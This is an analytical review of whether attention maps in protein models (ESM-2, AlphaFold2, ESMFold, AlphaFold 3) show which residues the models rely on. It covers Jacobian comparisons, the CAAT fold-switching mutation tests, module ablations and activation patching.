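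Similar problems affect models of RNA. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports memorisation in common tests of RNA structure prediction, and finds that the categorical Jacobian is noisier for RNA models than a method that perturbs their internal representations. The accuracy of the Jacobian and of attention heads on one kind of molecule may not carry over to another.

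### What agreement with the Jacobian adds

If an attention map matches the contacts in a crystal structure, that only makes it plausible that the map shows which residues the model relies on. Agreement with the model's Jacobian is better evidence, because the Jacobian measures how predictions at one residue change when another is replaced. If a head gives a high weight to residues 30 and 120, and replacing residue 30 changes the model's predictions at residue 120, then the weight corresponds to a real dependence between that pair in the model.

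Thorstenson found a Jaccard index (shared pairs divided by all distinct pairs on the two lists) of about 0.59 between the top pairs of the two methods. Two lists of 100 pairs with this index share about 74. Some overlap is expected by chance when both lists consist mostly of contacts. If a protein had 200 long-range contacts and each method found 75 of them independently, they would share only about 28. Two versions of the Jacobian, one based on output scores and one on internal vectors, had an index of 0.73, or about 84 shared pairs out of 100. The ten heads therefore agree with perturbation almost as well as two perturbation methods agree with each other.

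That is encouraging for anyone who reads attention maps, but both methods easily find pairs that covary strongly in evolution, so their lists would overlap even if ESM-2 computed its predictions without these ten heads. The agreement also applies to an average of selected heads after APC, so we can infer little from it about the map of an arbitrary head. Most of the 660 heads are poor guides to contacts.

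The heads' higher accuracy also doesn't make them more faithful than the Jacobian. A faithful map would reproduce the model's dependences, including those that don't correspond to contacts. Where the heads find a true contact that the Jacobian misses, the model may encode the contact without using it for that prediction, or another residue may compensate for the substitution. Thorstenson concludes that the Jacobian's runs are "reconstructing" what the attention patterns already represent. This is a fair reading for contact prediction, but when the question is reliance, the Jacobian is the measurement against which the attention map has to be tested.

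### Would the model miss these heads?

Selecting attention heads by contact labels can't show which residues a structure predictor relies on, because the labels come from crystal structures and the selection doesn't use the model's output.

The position of the contact heads gives some reason to doubt that their weights show which residues the model relies on. In ESM-2, these heads are mostly in the last few of its 33 layers. In TapeBert, Vig and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict contacts from either the residue vectors or the attention weights of each layer. The vectors gained contact information gradually over many layers, but the weights showed it only in the last one or two. The model may therefore have already worked out much of the contact information before it appears in an attention map.

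Thorstenson ablated layers rather than heads, replacing the vectors at a chosen layer with an average vector from other proteins and then computing the Jacobian. Precision fell from 73.3% to 68.0% for layer 32 and to 60.5% for layer 16, and Thorstenson infers that the model assembles contact information gradually. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the described method, because if every position held the same fixed vector after layer 16, later layers could not detect a substitution and the Jacobian would be zero. The experiment presumably removed less than this, and the result can't show where the contacts come from until we know what it removed.

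Evidence from other language models is mixed. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe pruning experiments on a translation model, in which removing heads with no recognisable function did little harm to performance. Heads with a clear function, such as the contact heads, might therefore be the ones that matter. But the survey also cites language models whose attention weights no longer depended on the input, and whose scores on six benchmarks fell by only 8% on average. In the protein model ESM-3, Pomerants and colleagues identified heads by their effect on the output, which is appropriate for a claim about what the model uses, but their task was completing repeated segments rather than predicting contacts.

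A direct test on ESM-2 would switch off the ten contact heads and, separately for comparison, ten other heads from the same layers. If the model relies on the contact heads, it should get worse at predicting masked residues, especially where a residue's contact partner reveals its identity, and those contacts should disappear from the Jacobian. If nothing changes, other heads may be compensating. In Thorstenson's ranking, accuracy drops off only after about the first 30 heads, so removing all of these would be a fairer test than removing ten. Testing structure prediction would also require running ESMFold.

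### Attention to distant sites

Allosteric sites are a harder test than contacts. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe work by Kannan and colleagues, who predicted these sites from the attention that ESM-1b and ESM-2 place between the active site and residues far from it in space. These pairs would be false positives for a score trained on contacts. Covariation may explain why the approach could work, since two residues that depend on each other for the protein's function can vary together without touching.

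A correct prediction would not show whether the model relies on the allosteric residue, but the categorical Jacobian could help settle this. If replacing that residue changes the model's amino-acid predictions at the active site more than replacing other residues at a similar distance does, the attention weight marks a residue the model responds to. Even then, the response reflects which amino acids tend to occur together in evolved proteins. Laboratory experiments would be needed to find out whether a drug bound at the allosteric site would change the enzyme's activity.

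## Testing AlphaFold's attention by mutating the residues it marks

If AlphaFold relies on the residues highlighted in its attention maps, mutating those residues should change the predicted structure more than mutating others does. One research group tested this on proteins that can take two different folds. For some of these proteins, mutating one to three highlighted positions was enough to make AlphaFold predict the other fold, and mutating positions that weren't highlighted had less effect. This gives some support to using attention maps to find the residues AlphaFold relies on. But the score the group used to find these residues combines attention with a measure of how much two sequences differ, and that measure alone might find many of the same residues.

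### Vertical lines in an attention map

An attention map has a row for each residue that collects information and a column for each residue that supplies it. A bright column, or vertical line, marks a residue that many others attend to. Jumper and colleagues plotted some of AlphaFold2's attention patterns in the supplement to their paper. *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions*, a preprint from December 2025, credits AlphaFold's developers with the idea of reading vertical lines as interacting amino acids.

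In a protein of 69 residues, the weights of one head add up to 69, so an average column adds up to 1. If every residue gave residue 32 a weight of 0.2, that column would add up to 13.8 and appear as a vertical line. Such a line doesn't show contacts, and average product correction mostly removes it. A reviewer for Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company that comments publicly on preprints, noticed that attention produces these lines while the categorical Jacobian picks out pairs of residues, and wondered whether the lines occur only with fold-switching proteins or in AlphaFold generally.

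A vertical line could also be an attention sink, and mutating the residue can help to find out.

### Why two folds make a good test

XCL1, also called lymphotactin, is a human signalling protein from the chemokine family. It switches between the usual chemokine fold and a second fold that forms dimers, or pairs of chains. Switching requires the middle of three neighbouring strands to turn over and shift by one residue, which replaces all the hydrogen bonds between the strands.

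RfaH, a bacterial protein that regulates transcription, changes even more visibly. The domain at the end of its chain is a pair of helices, but it refolds into strands once RfaH binds RNA polymerase and a particular stretch of DNA. Lee and Porter (2026), from the group that developed the attention test, estimate in their review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds.

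When a protein has two known folds, researchers can check which one AlphaFold predicts after a mutation. The change from helices to strands is far larger than the random variation between runs, whereas a typical point mutation changes the structure so little that the effect can be hard to detect.

The score should cover only the part of the protein that switches. If 50 residues in a chain of 160 refold and the other 110 stay exactly in place, the TM-score for the whole chain would be at least 110/160, or 0.69, even after a complete switch. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, scored the switching regions separately for this reason.

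### How CAAT scores residues

The preprint introduces the Conformational Attention Analysis Tool (CAAT), which builds on ColabFold and saves AlphaFold2's attention maps during a prediction. CAAT runs five models by default and can also analyse maps saved earlier, according to its *Usage* page.

*XCL1 Example*, in the tool's documentation, compares XCL1 with Anc0, a reconstructed ancestor. Software infers the sequences of such ancestors from those of related modern proteins. The biologist Dishman then made these ancestors in the laboratory to find out how they fold, as described in Physics Today's *evolutionary insights into shape shifting proteins*. The nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements, summarised in *One sequence, two structures*, suggest that XCL1 came from an ancestor with the ordinary chemokine fold. Later ancestors mostly adopted the second fold before XCL1 reached its modern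 form.

CAAT first predicts the structures of both proteins. For each protein, it averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, which gives every residue a score for how much attention it receives. It then aligns the two sequences and compares the residues at matching positions:

$$D_i=\big(A_i^{\mathrm{XCL1}}-A_i^{\mathrm{Anc0}}\big)\times(-B_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the average attention at position $i$, and $B_i$ comes from BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores each pair of amino acids by how readily one replaces the other in evolution. Common exchanges have positive scores and rare ones have negative scores. Because of the minus sign, a residue scores highly if it receives more attention in XCL1 and the ancestor has a very different amino acid in its place.

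The formula has odd effects at other positions. This table uses real amino acids and BLOSUM62 values, but invented attention values.

| Residue in XCL1 | Residue in Anc0 | Attention in XCL1 | Attention in Anc0 | −BLOSUM62 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glycine 32 | Cysteine | 0.020 | 0.015 | 3 | 0.015 |
| Valine 59 | Alanine | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Tryptophan 55 | Tryptophan | 0.020 | 0.025 | −11 | 0.055 |

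The valine has by far the largest difference in attention but scores zero, because the exchange of valine for alanine is neutral in BLOSUM62. The tryptophan scores highest, although it is the same in both proteins and receives less attention in XCL1. CAAT's code may handle such cases separately, but the documented formula does not.

Averaging over all heads also hides what any single head does. If one of AlphaFold2's 384 row-attention heads put all its attention on a single residue, that residue's average weight over these heads would rise by less than 0.003, compared with a typical value of about 0.014 (1/69). A residue therefore stands out only if many heads attend to it. The documentation doesn't specify which of AlphaFold2's four kinds of attention go into the average, although their weights mean different things.

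CAAT uses neither value vectors nor gates, so it has the same faults as any raw attention map. A good result would be somewhat surprising and therefore more interesting.

### What happened after the mutations

According to the preprint's abstract, modifying the positions that CAAT identified changed AlphaFold's predictions substantially. Modifying positions that CAAT ignored changed them less, "regardless of experimental ground truth". CAAT therefore seems to have ignored some positions where experiments had shown that a mutation matters. If so, it was better at finding the residues AlphaFold responds to than those that matter in the real protein, which is what a faithful attribution method should do.

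Lee and Porter add that the patterns consist of one to three amino acids, and that mutating them is enough to switch the folds that both AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 predict. CAAT finds the positions in AlphaFold2 alone.

Neither the abstract, the documentation nor the review gives the number of proteins tested, the share of mutations that switched the fold or the gap between marked and ignored positions. Without these numbers, "less" could mean that mutating the ignored positions almost never switched the fold or that it did so slightly less often. According to the abstract, CAAT finds some of the important positions, but it may have missed others.

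Laboratory experiments agreed with AlphaFold's response to the mutations in several cases, but Lee and Porter write that the switched models don't always match experimental results. Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026), from the same group, likewise report in the conference abstract *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* that some mutations can be enough to switch a protein's fold, while others only cause AlphaFold to predict the wrong structure.

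CAAT can correctly explain AlphaFold's prediction even when laboratory results contradict that prediction. If mutating residue 32 makes AlphaFold predict a different fold while the real protein keeps its original one, AlphaFold relies on residue 32 but mispredicts the mutation's effect. That mutation is still a failure for someone who wants to redesign the protein. CAAT can narrow down which mutations to try, but researchers still need to make the protein to test whether its fold changes.

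### Would a simpler rule find the same positions?

Comparing marked and ignored positions can't show how much the attention weights contribute, because CAAT's score also contains the BLOSUM62 factor. In the alignment of XCL1 and Anc0, 61 residues have a partner in the other protein. Of these, 25 are identical, 17 are similar enough to have a positive BLOSUM62 score, and five have a score of zero. Receiving more attention in XCL1 raises the score only at the remaining 14, so the sequences alone reduce the choice from 61 positions to 14.

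A biologist might choose some of the 14 without AlphaFold. Anc0 has four cysteines and XCL1 has only two. Cysteines can form bonds with each other that hold a fold in place, so the two positions where XCL1 has lost one would be obvious candidates. Those positions, threonine 10 and glycine 32, are both among the 14.

The type of mutation could also bias the test towards the marked positions. If the researchers replaced each residue with its counterpart from the other protein, the changes would tend to be drastic at the marked positions and mild at many of the unmarked ones. Replacing a valine with an isoleucine would be unlikely to switch the fold at any position. A fair control would use equally drastic substitutions at marked and unmarked positions.

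There are 469 ways to choose one, two or three of 14 positions. If researchers try many combinations of marked positions and report that one switches the fold, they should also try as many combinations of unmarked positions.

Conservation seems a less likely explanation. When Tan and Zhang hid the most conserved residues in AlphaFold2's input, the predicted fold changed only a little more often than when they hid random ones. Burial in the protein's core is harder to dismiss, because replacing a buried residue often destabilises real proteins. Researchers who study mutations take both seriously as simple predictors. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in whose title Tsishyn, Hermans and colleagues call residue conservation and solvent accessibility (the opposite of burial) "(almost) all you need" for predicting the effects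 of mutations.

Researchers have also used simulations to find influential residues. In *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues controlling the fold‐switch*, they simulated RfaH and chose eight residues in the domain that refolds. They replaced each with alanine and ran the variants through ColabFold, along with a positive control mutation and mutations of two randomly chosen residues that made few contacts in the simulations. They concluded that AlphaFold2's predictions confirmed the importance of the residues in this domain. Attention maps would have to identify influential residues better than such simulations to be worth using as a guide to mutations, although showing that the maps are faithful could require less.

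The simplest way to isolate the contribution of attention would be to rank positions by the BLOSUM62 factor alone, by the difference in attention alone, and by the product of the two. If mutating the positions chosen by BLOSUM62 alone switched AlphaFold's prediction as often as mutating those chosen by the product, the attention maps would have added nothing.

### How one mutation can do more than seventy

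Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 often kept a fold after they had replaced 40% of the residues, which seems to contradict the finding that three mutations or fewer can switch a fold. The difference may be partly because XCL1 and RfaH are close to a boundary between two predictions.

Clore and colleagues found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier, which adds up a contribution from each residue and chooses according to whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose the total for a fold switcher is 0.2 in favour of the dimer. A single mutation that subtracts 0.5 brings it to −0.3 and changes the predicted fold. If the total for an ordinary protein is 20, forty such mutations would only bring it to zero. The same mutation therefore shifts both totals equally but changes the predicted fold only in the fold switcher.

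This doesn't fully explain the difference, because AlphaFold 3's predictions also changed little when Feldman and colleagues mutated the known switching sites of 15 fold switchers. But they chose the mutations from laboratory evidence, whereas CAAT selects them using AlphaFold2's attention. CAAT's developers also found that AlphaFold responds less to mutations at positions CAAT doesn't select, regardless of the experimental evidence, so the two results are consistent if AlphaFold bases its choice of fold on the wrong residues. The average TM-score of 0.63 that Feldman and colleagues report for these proteins could also hide some switches if it covers the whole chain, as the 160-residue example shows.

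The alignment probably matters as well, since a few mutations leave it almost unchanged. *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* gives the example of the enzyme isocyanide hydratase, in which replacing a single aspartate with alanine rearranges the loops where two chains meet. For *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models*, researchers modelled this mutation once in the protein's own sequence only and once in every sequence of the alignment. They had already obtained alternative structures of proteins by replacing several whole columns of the alignment with alanines.

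Changing the alignment alone can change AlphaFold2's prediction. Lee and Porter report that AlphaFold2 predicts a mixture of helices and strands for a designed protein called Sa1 V90T when given the full alignment. When they aligned the protein with just one relative that folds into three helices, AlphaFold2 predicted three helices instead. If CAAT's developers used small alignments or none for their mutated proteins, switching the prediction would have been much easier than in Feldman and colleagues' experiments.

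### Memorised folds or evolutionary evidence?

Lauren Porter's group at the US National Library of Medicine developed CAAT. The group has argued for several years that AlphaFold predicts alternative folds by reproducing structures memorized from its training data. In this account, the residues that CAAT marks are cues that lead the network to reproduce one memorized structure or the other.

Chakravarty and colleagues tested AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 on 92 fold-switching proteins whose structures were mostly in the training data. They generated more than 280,000 models with several methods and found both folds for 32 proteins. They then generated about the same number of models for seven fold switchers outside the training data, and AlphaFold captured the switch in only one. Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH, and Chakravarty and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that all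 five switch.

A low success rate on new proteins doesn't prove memorisation, since the new proteins could be harder to predict. Other findings are more specific evidence of it. AlphaFold2 predicted several alternative folds from a single sequence in one pass, without an alignment from which to infer covariation. The alignments for 56 of the 92 proteins contained evidence for both folds, but AlphaFold2 missed one fold in 35 of these. AlphaFold can also miss differences between closely related proteins. Interleukin-18, an immune protein, has a different structure before cells cut it to its mature form. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* shows that AlphaFold 3 gives the uncut protein the mature structure, which was in the training data.

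Wayment-Steele and colleagues, in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, take the opposing view. Their method, AF-Cluster, divides an alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold2 on each group, because different branches of a protein family may carry evidence for different folds. They tested it on KaiB, a protein in the biological clock of cyanobacteria. AF-Cluster predicted that one KaiB variant would have the opposite fold from the best-studied variant, and NMR confirmed this. They also designed three mutations to switch a bacterial KaiB to its other fold and verified their effect in the laboratory.

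These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold2 can respond correctly to small differences in sequence. The researchers chose the mutations without attention maps, so their success didn't depend on knowing where the network attends. But AlphaFold2 may have learned both KaiB folds in training and only had to pick the right one, so the experiments don't rule out memorisation.

In *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, Porter's group disputes AF-Cluster's results for RfaH. Wayment-Steele and colleagues had reported that models of the helical form had an average confidence of 73.9 when predicted from clusters and 68.6 when predicted from the full alignment. Porter's group ran AlphaFold2 250 times on the full alignment, and only 2% of the models had a confidence near 68.6.

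Wayment-Steele and colleagues responded with an experiment described in Lee and Porter's review. AlphaFold2 predicted the correct folds of RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2, at least half the time from 12 of 345 clusters. It did so less often after the researchers shuffled the amino acids within each column of these 12 clusters. Shuffling keeps each column's composition but destroys its covariation with other columns, so they concluded that AlphaFold2 had used the covariation. However, shuffling also scrambles every sequence in the cluster, so it would also harm the predictions if AlphaFold2 were matching the sequences to a memorised structure.

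Lee and Porter responded by running the same 12 clusters through CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 retrained without the alternative folds. None of its 1,200 models matched the experimental structures, although CFold does predict one form of each protein correctly from full alignments. This shows that the clusters were not enough for a network that hadn't been trained on the folds. It doesn't show that AlphaFold2 made no use of the covariation in the clusters, because a network might need training on a fold before it can use weak evidence for it. The evidence better supports Lee and Porter's claim that AlphaFold2 needs prior training on the folds than their claim that covariation doesn't drive these predictions.

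Both sides agree that a few mutations can change which fold AlphaFold2 predicts. For CAAT, their dispute affects how to interpret a marked residue. If the network retrieves stored structures, the residue may only help identify which one to retrieve, and mutating the real protein there may have no effect. The residue is more likely to matter to the protein itself if the network bases its prediction on evolutionary evidence.

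To help explain why AlphaFold predicted XCL1's dimer fold far too often, a public reviewer of the preprint suggested searching the training data for structures that resemble each of the protein's two folds. The reviewer suspected that the data contained either only the dimer or many more structures like it. Having more dimer-like structures would be surprising, since the whole chemokine family shares the other fold. Chakravarty and colleagues explain an incorrect AlphaFold 3 model of XCL1 differently. They think the network correctly detected which residues should be close together but misassigned some of these contacts. In a dimer, a contact within one chain can be mistaken for one between the two chains, so an attention map could highlight the right residues while the predicted structure is wrong.

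### Ordinary proteins and other uses of the result

Most proteins have one fold, so AlphaFold has no second known structure to switch to when one of their residues changes. CAAT also compares attention in two proteins with different folds to find residues that determine which fold results. A residue that both folds need could receive a lot of attention in both proteins and cancel out when CAAT subtracts one protein's attention from the other's. A bright vertical line in a single attention map of 6KWC, the protein used in the VizFold demonstrations, does not come from such a comparison.

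Researchers could still adapt the test to ordinary proteins. They could mutate the residues that receive the most attention and, as a control, residues that receive little attention but are equally buried and conserved. They could then measure local strain or individual distances instead of looking for a change in the overall fold.

Mutating the marked residues also affected AlphaFold 3, which has a different trunk and different attention layers. This suggests that the residues matter beyond AlphaFold2, but it also gives the attention weights a smaller role in explaining why those residues matter. AlphaFold 3 never used AlphaFold2's attention maps, so the two models may respond to the same residues because they learned from largely the same structures. In AlphaFold2, the residues could influence the prediction through the outer product mean or triangle multiplication, while the attention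 maps only reflect their importance. Mutating a residue changes its contribution through attention and these other operations at once, so it can't show whether the prediction depends on the attention the residue receives.

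## Removing attention modules and replacing internal representations

Researchers can test the attention layers directly by altering the network and keeping the protein the same. In an ablation, they switch off part of the network and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In activation patching, they copy an internal representation from one protein's run into another's and check whether the predicted structure changes to match. OpenFold still predicted the right fold for most proteins after the attention layers whose maps people usually plot were removed. In ESMFold, attention maps late in the network changed along with the predicted structure, but the structure hardly depended on that change.

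### Skipping modules in OpenFold

Hayes and Krishnan ran OpenFold with AlphaFold2's weights on proteins that were not in its training data. They kept the 154 proteins for which the intact network reached a TM-score above 0.7 against the experimental structure. They then skipped one kind of module in every Evoformer block. The residual connections pass a skipped module's input on unchanged. They also replaced the trunk's final output with zeros. The table shows how much the TM-score fell, averaged over three runs without recycling, and how this drop correlated with protein length.

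| Change to the network | Loss in TM-score | Correlation with length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip column attention | Largest of any attention type | 0.40 |
| Skip row attention | Small for most proteins | −0.07 |
| Skip triangle attention | Very small for most proteins | −0.19 |
| Skip row and triangle attention | Median 0.089 | −0.13 |
| Skip triangle multiplication | Varies widely | 0.08 |
| Skip MSA transition | Median 0.829 | 0.34 |
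| Skip pair transition | Median 0.765 | 0.56 |
| Set final MSA representation to zero | Small for most proteins | 0.46 |
| Set final pair representation to zero | Large | 0.38 |

A loss of 0.089 would lower a protein's score from 0.95 to about 0.86, which still clearly indicates the same fold. A loss of 0.829 leaves a score of at most 0.171, about what two unrelated structures would get.

Without row and triangle attention, the Evoformer blocks have no attention between residues or between residue pairs. Information can still move between residues through the outer product mean and triangle multiplication, and the structure module has its own attention. The small stack that processes the extra sequences may also have kept some row attention, if Hayes and Krishnan skipped modules only in the 48 main blocks. Even so, a typical protein in this test kept its fold without any row or triangle maps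 from those blocks. Column attention worked without the other two types, but row attention alone or triangle attention alone gave poor structures.

The losses varied a lot between proteins, and the predictions for some clearly depended on row or triangle attention. Protein length explains little of this variation. Its correlations with the losses for row attention, for row and triangle attention together, and for triangle multiplication are not statistically significant, and the strongest correlation, for the pair transition, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Before interpreting a row map for a particular protein, one could skip row attention for that protein and see whether the prediction changes.

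### Which operation did they skip?

Hayes and Krishnan's text reverses the usual meanings of row and column attention, so the interpretation of their result depends on whether they selected modules by name or by description. If they used the names in OpenFold's code, the harmful change was removing attention across related sequences. If they followed their own descriptions, it was removing attention between the residues of one sequence, and the maps that people usually plot would come from the most important attention type, not from one that most proteins can do without.

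The first reading is more likely. OpenFold's modules already have the usual names, and Hayes and Krishnan list row attention before column attention, which is the order in the code. They also conclude from the success of column attention alone that OpenFold relies heavily on evolutionary relationships, which makes sense only if column attention compares related sequences rather than residues within one sequence. The TM-scores can't distinguish the two readings, because either operation could plausibly be essential. Confirming the first reading would require the code that skipped the modules, so what follows assumes the usual definitions.

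### Why skipping a module everywhere can mislead

If removing a module reduces accuracy only slightly, the intact network may still use it. Two modules may supply much the same information, as in the earlier example where either residue A or residue B was enough. Triangle attention and triangle multiplication seem to overlap in this way. Skipping triangle attention alone reduced accuracy only slightly, and many proteins were still predicted well without triangle multiplication, but skipping both led to poor structures. Row attention could also affect local details in many of the proteins that kept their fold, and TM-score would barely reflect those effects.

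The choice of proteins may also make some modules look less important than they are. Hayes and Krishnan excluded every protein that OpenFold predicted badly to begin with, and a module that adds a little extra evidence might matter most for those proteins.

A large loss can also be misleading, because each block learned to work with inputs that the earlier modules had shaped. If a researcher skips a module 48 times, the differences accumulate, and later layers receive vectors unlike any from training. Hayes and Krishnan relate the large losses from skipping transitions to research suggesting that these layers hold crucial knowledge in language models. But the network might fail just as badly if the transitions mainly kept the vectors in a range that the next layer could handle.

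As a control for the two final representations, they replaced the real values with random noise of the same average and spread instead of zeros. Replacing the pair representation again ruined the structure, while replacing the MSA representation had little effect, so the difference between the two is not an artefact of using zeros. A comparable control for the skipped modules would replace each module's output with its average over many other proteins. Skipping a module in only a few blocks at a time would also keep the later inputs closer to normal.

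Retraining the network without a module, as Jumper and colleagues did for triangle attention, avoids this problem. However, it only shows that a retrained network can predict structures well without the module, and the published AlphaFold2 could still use it.

### Transplanting a hairpin into ESMFold

Activation patching partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because the inserted vectors come from a real protein, although they may not fit their new surroundings. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two simple shapes, the beta hairpin and the helix-turn-helix. A beta hairpin is two strands that lie side by side and run in opposite directions, joined by a tight turn. A helix-turn-helix is two helices joined by a short loop.

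In one experiment, researchers ran a donor protein with a hairpin through ESMFold and saved the hairpin's residue and pair vectors. They then ran a target protein with a helix-turn-helix and replaced its vectors in that region with the donor's, lining up the two loops. If the finished structure had a hairpin there, the donor's vectors had been enough to change the shape.

In the extended study, which added OpenFold and Boltz-1, Lu and colleagues tried about 10,000 combinations of donor and target, including helices transplanted into hairpins. The regions were 15 to 20 residues long. Replacing both kinds of vector in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of cases. In those cases, they then replaced only one kind of vector in a single block.

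Patching residue vectors worked in blocks 0 to 7 of ESMFold and succeeded about 40% of the time at block 0. Patching pair vectors started to work around block 25 and reached about 20% near block 35. These rates cover only the combinations in which full patching had worked, so they equal roughly 16% and 8% of all combinations tried. OpenFold and Boltz-1 showed a similar order, except that pair patches worked across nearly the whole trunk of Boltz-1, where the residue vectors don't overwrite them.

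To follow the information from the residue vectors, Lu and colleagues measured how far the target's pair representation $z$ had moved towards the donor's:

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle z_{\mathrm{patched}}-z_{\mathrm{target}},\;z_{\mathrm{donor}}-z_{\mathrm{target}}\rangle}{\lVert z_{\mathrm{donor}}-z_{\mathrm{target}}\rVert^2}$$

The value is 0 if the patch has had no effect and 1 if the pair representation matches the donor's. After a patch to the residue vectors at block 0, the value rose quickly over about ten blocks and then changed slowly. It didn't rise when the researchers blocked the step that writes from the residue vectors into the pair representation. Switching off that step for 15 blocks starting early in the trunk also reduced hairpin formation to nearly zero, but starting after block 12 did not.

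The information that turned a helix into a hairpin passed from residues to pairs in a step that has no attention weights, so no attention map shows this transfer. Attention may still have mixed information between the residue vectors before this step.

### Pushing residues towards a charge

Lu and colleagues identified electric charge as one of the properties that pass through this step. They averaged the vectors of positively charged residues (lysine, arginine and histidine), subtracted the average for negatively charged ones (aspartate and glutamate), and used the difference as a "charge direction". With the amino-acid sequence unchanged, adding this direction to a residue's vector makes the network treat the residue as more positive, and subtracting it does the opposite.

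In about 500 cases per model, they made one helix of a helix-turn-helix more positive and the other more negative. Many natural hairpins have this pattern, and the opposite charges help hold their strands together. The change produced hairpins in all three models, mostly when they made it in early blocks. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart in ESMFold. Opposite charges drew two helices together, whichever of them was positive. This symmetry makes it more likely that the networks respond to charge itself rather than to some other difference between amino acids such as lysine and glutamate.

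A lysine can therefore influence the predicted structure through its charge even if every attention head gives it a low weight. But the experiment shifted all the residues of two helices at once, by three standard deviations, so it doesn't show how much the prediction relies on any single charged residue. That reliance could be very small because neighbouring charges are redundant.

### Attention that follows the structure

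Lu and colleagues tested how the pair bias affects attention late in ESMFold's trunk by inserting a donor's pair vectors at block 27. Attention between residues in contact only in the donor rose by up to 400%, and attention between residues in contact only in the target fell. A 400% rise can still be small in absolute terms, for example from 0.01 to 0.05.

They then removed the pair bias after inserting the donor's vectors, and hairpins formed only slightly less often. The hairpins should have disappeared if they had formed because attention now connected the right residues. In the extended study, removing the bias over 15 blocks, wherever they were in the trunk, also had little effect on hairpins produced by a patch at block 0.

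The late attention maps therefore reflected the predicted contacts and changed with them, although the hairpins mostly didn't depend on this. Without the removal experiment, readers could easily have concluded that the change in attention caused the change in structure. However, Lu and colleagues removed only the bias, so the heads could still match queries with keys, and ESMFold may need its sequence attention for other purposes.

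The pair representation affects the structure more directly, because the structure module takes it as input. In late blocks, a linear formula could predict the distance between two residues from their pair vector with an R² of about 0.9 in all three models, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Shifting pair vectors along the direction that encodes short distances pulled two helices together and produced hairpins. In ESMFold, this created the hydrogen bonds of a hairpin in up to 40% of cases. But the shift was 20 standard deviations, far beyond normal variation, so the result shows that the structure responds to this direction, but not how strongly it responds to ordinary differences between proteins.

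Lu and colleagues also converted OpenFold's pair vectors with a linear formula and inserted them into ESMFold. At the best block, this produced the donor's shape in about 15% of cases, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own vectors. The two networks therefore represent pairs of residues in similar ways, although there is no reason to expect a given head in one to match a particular head in the other.

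All these experiments concern short, local shapes. Lu and colleagues note that contacts between distant parts of a chain may depend on different mechanisms. The altered structures had low confidence scores, and some had colliding atoms or breaks in the chain. The researchers turned off recycling, which matters little for short proteins but more for long ones.

### Inside AlphaFold 3

Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, examined AlphaFold 3's internal representations instead of its attention weights. They saved the residue vectors and the pair representation before and after the MSA module, and after the Pairformer's first and last passes. Their main dataset was 400 single-chain proteins released after the training cutoff.

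In AlphaFold 3, a linear formula predicted distances between residues from the pair representation with an R² of 0.31 at the first of these points and 0.47 at the last, both much lower than the 0.9 in the other three models. The two studies used different proteins and chose residue pairs differently, so the gap may not mean that AlphaFold 3 encodes distances less clearly. It is still a reason not to assume that the ESMFold results apply to AlphaFold 3.

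Feldman and Skolnick also replaced the pair representation just before the distogram head, a side output that gives a probability for each range of distances between two residues. They copied the representation from a nearly perfect prediction into AlphaFold 3's runs on proteins it had predicted badly. The distance probabilities became much sharper, which they take as evidence that certainty about a structure can be transferred between unrelated proteins.

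This patch is weaker evidence than the hairpin experiments. The distogram head computes the probabilities for residues $i$ and $j$ from just two pair vectors:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(p_{ij}W+p_{ji}W+2b\big)$$

If both vectors come from the donor, the result must be the donor's probabilities. The distances became more certain because the donor's were more certain, and any layer that handles each pair separately would do the same. Feldman and Skolnick didn't pass the patched representation to the diffusion module, which computes AlphaFold 3's coordinates, so the experiment can't show whether the structure would have changed accordingly.

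Feldman and Skolnick's mutation experiments help explain why AlphaFold 3 so often kept a fold in their earlier study with Brogi. With the original alignment, mutations left the representations almost unchanged until the Pairformer, and the later changes closely tracked changes in the structure. When Feldman and Skolnick removed the alignment, replacing just 10% of the residues drastically altered the predictions. The alignment therefore seems to keep the fold stable. But even before mutation, predictions without the alignment were poor, with an average TM-score of 0.54 compared with 0.94 with it, and poor predictions may simply be easier to disturb.

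Ten related sequences that were 30% to 60% identical to the protein were enough to give predictions with an average TM-score of 0.92 against those from the full alignment. Ten nearly identical sequences helped little in a related test on 61 proteins, and sequences from unrelated families didn't help at all. An attribution that covers only the protein's own residues would miss this dependence on a few distant relatives.

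### Forty-six fold-switching pairs

Feldman and Skolnick also tested AlphaFold 3 on 46 pairs of experimental structures in which the same region takes two different folds. The two predictions for that region differed by only 2.0 ångströms on average, compared with 9.3 for randomly chosen regions of the same proteins. The predictions were on average 7.4 ångströms from the experimental structures. The pair representations of the two predictions were already very similar after the Pairformer's first pass, so the similarity between the predicted folds doesn't originate in the diffusion module.

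Feldman and Skolnick describe each pair as two states of the same underlying sequence. If the two inputs are nearly identical, a network would likely predict the same fold for both, especially as they generated only one structure per input. The test therefore shows that AlphaFold 3 doesn't produce both folds as separate predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether an important mutation would change the network's prediction. It doesn't contradict the CAAT experiments, in which a few selected mutations switched the predicted fold.

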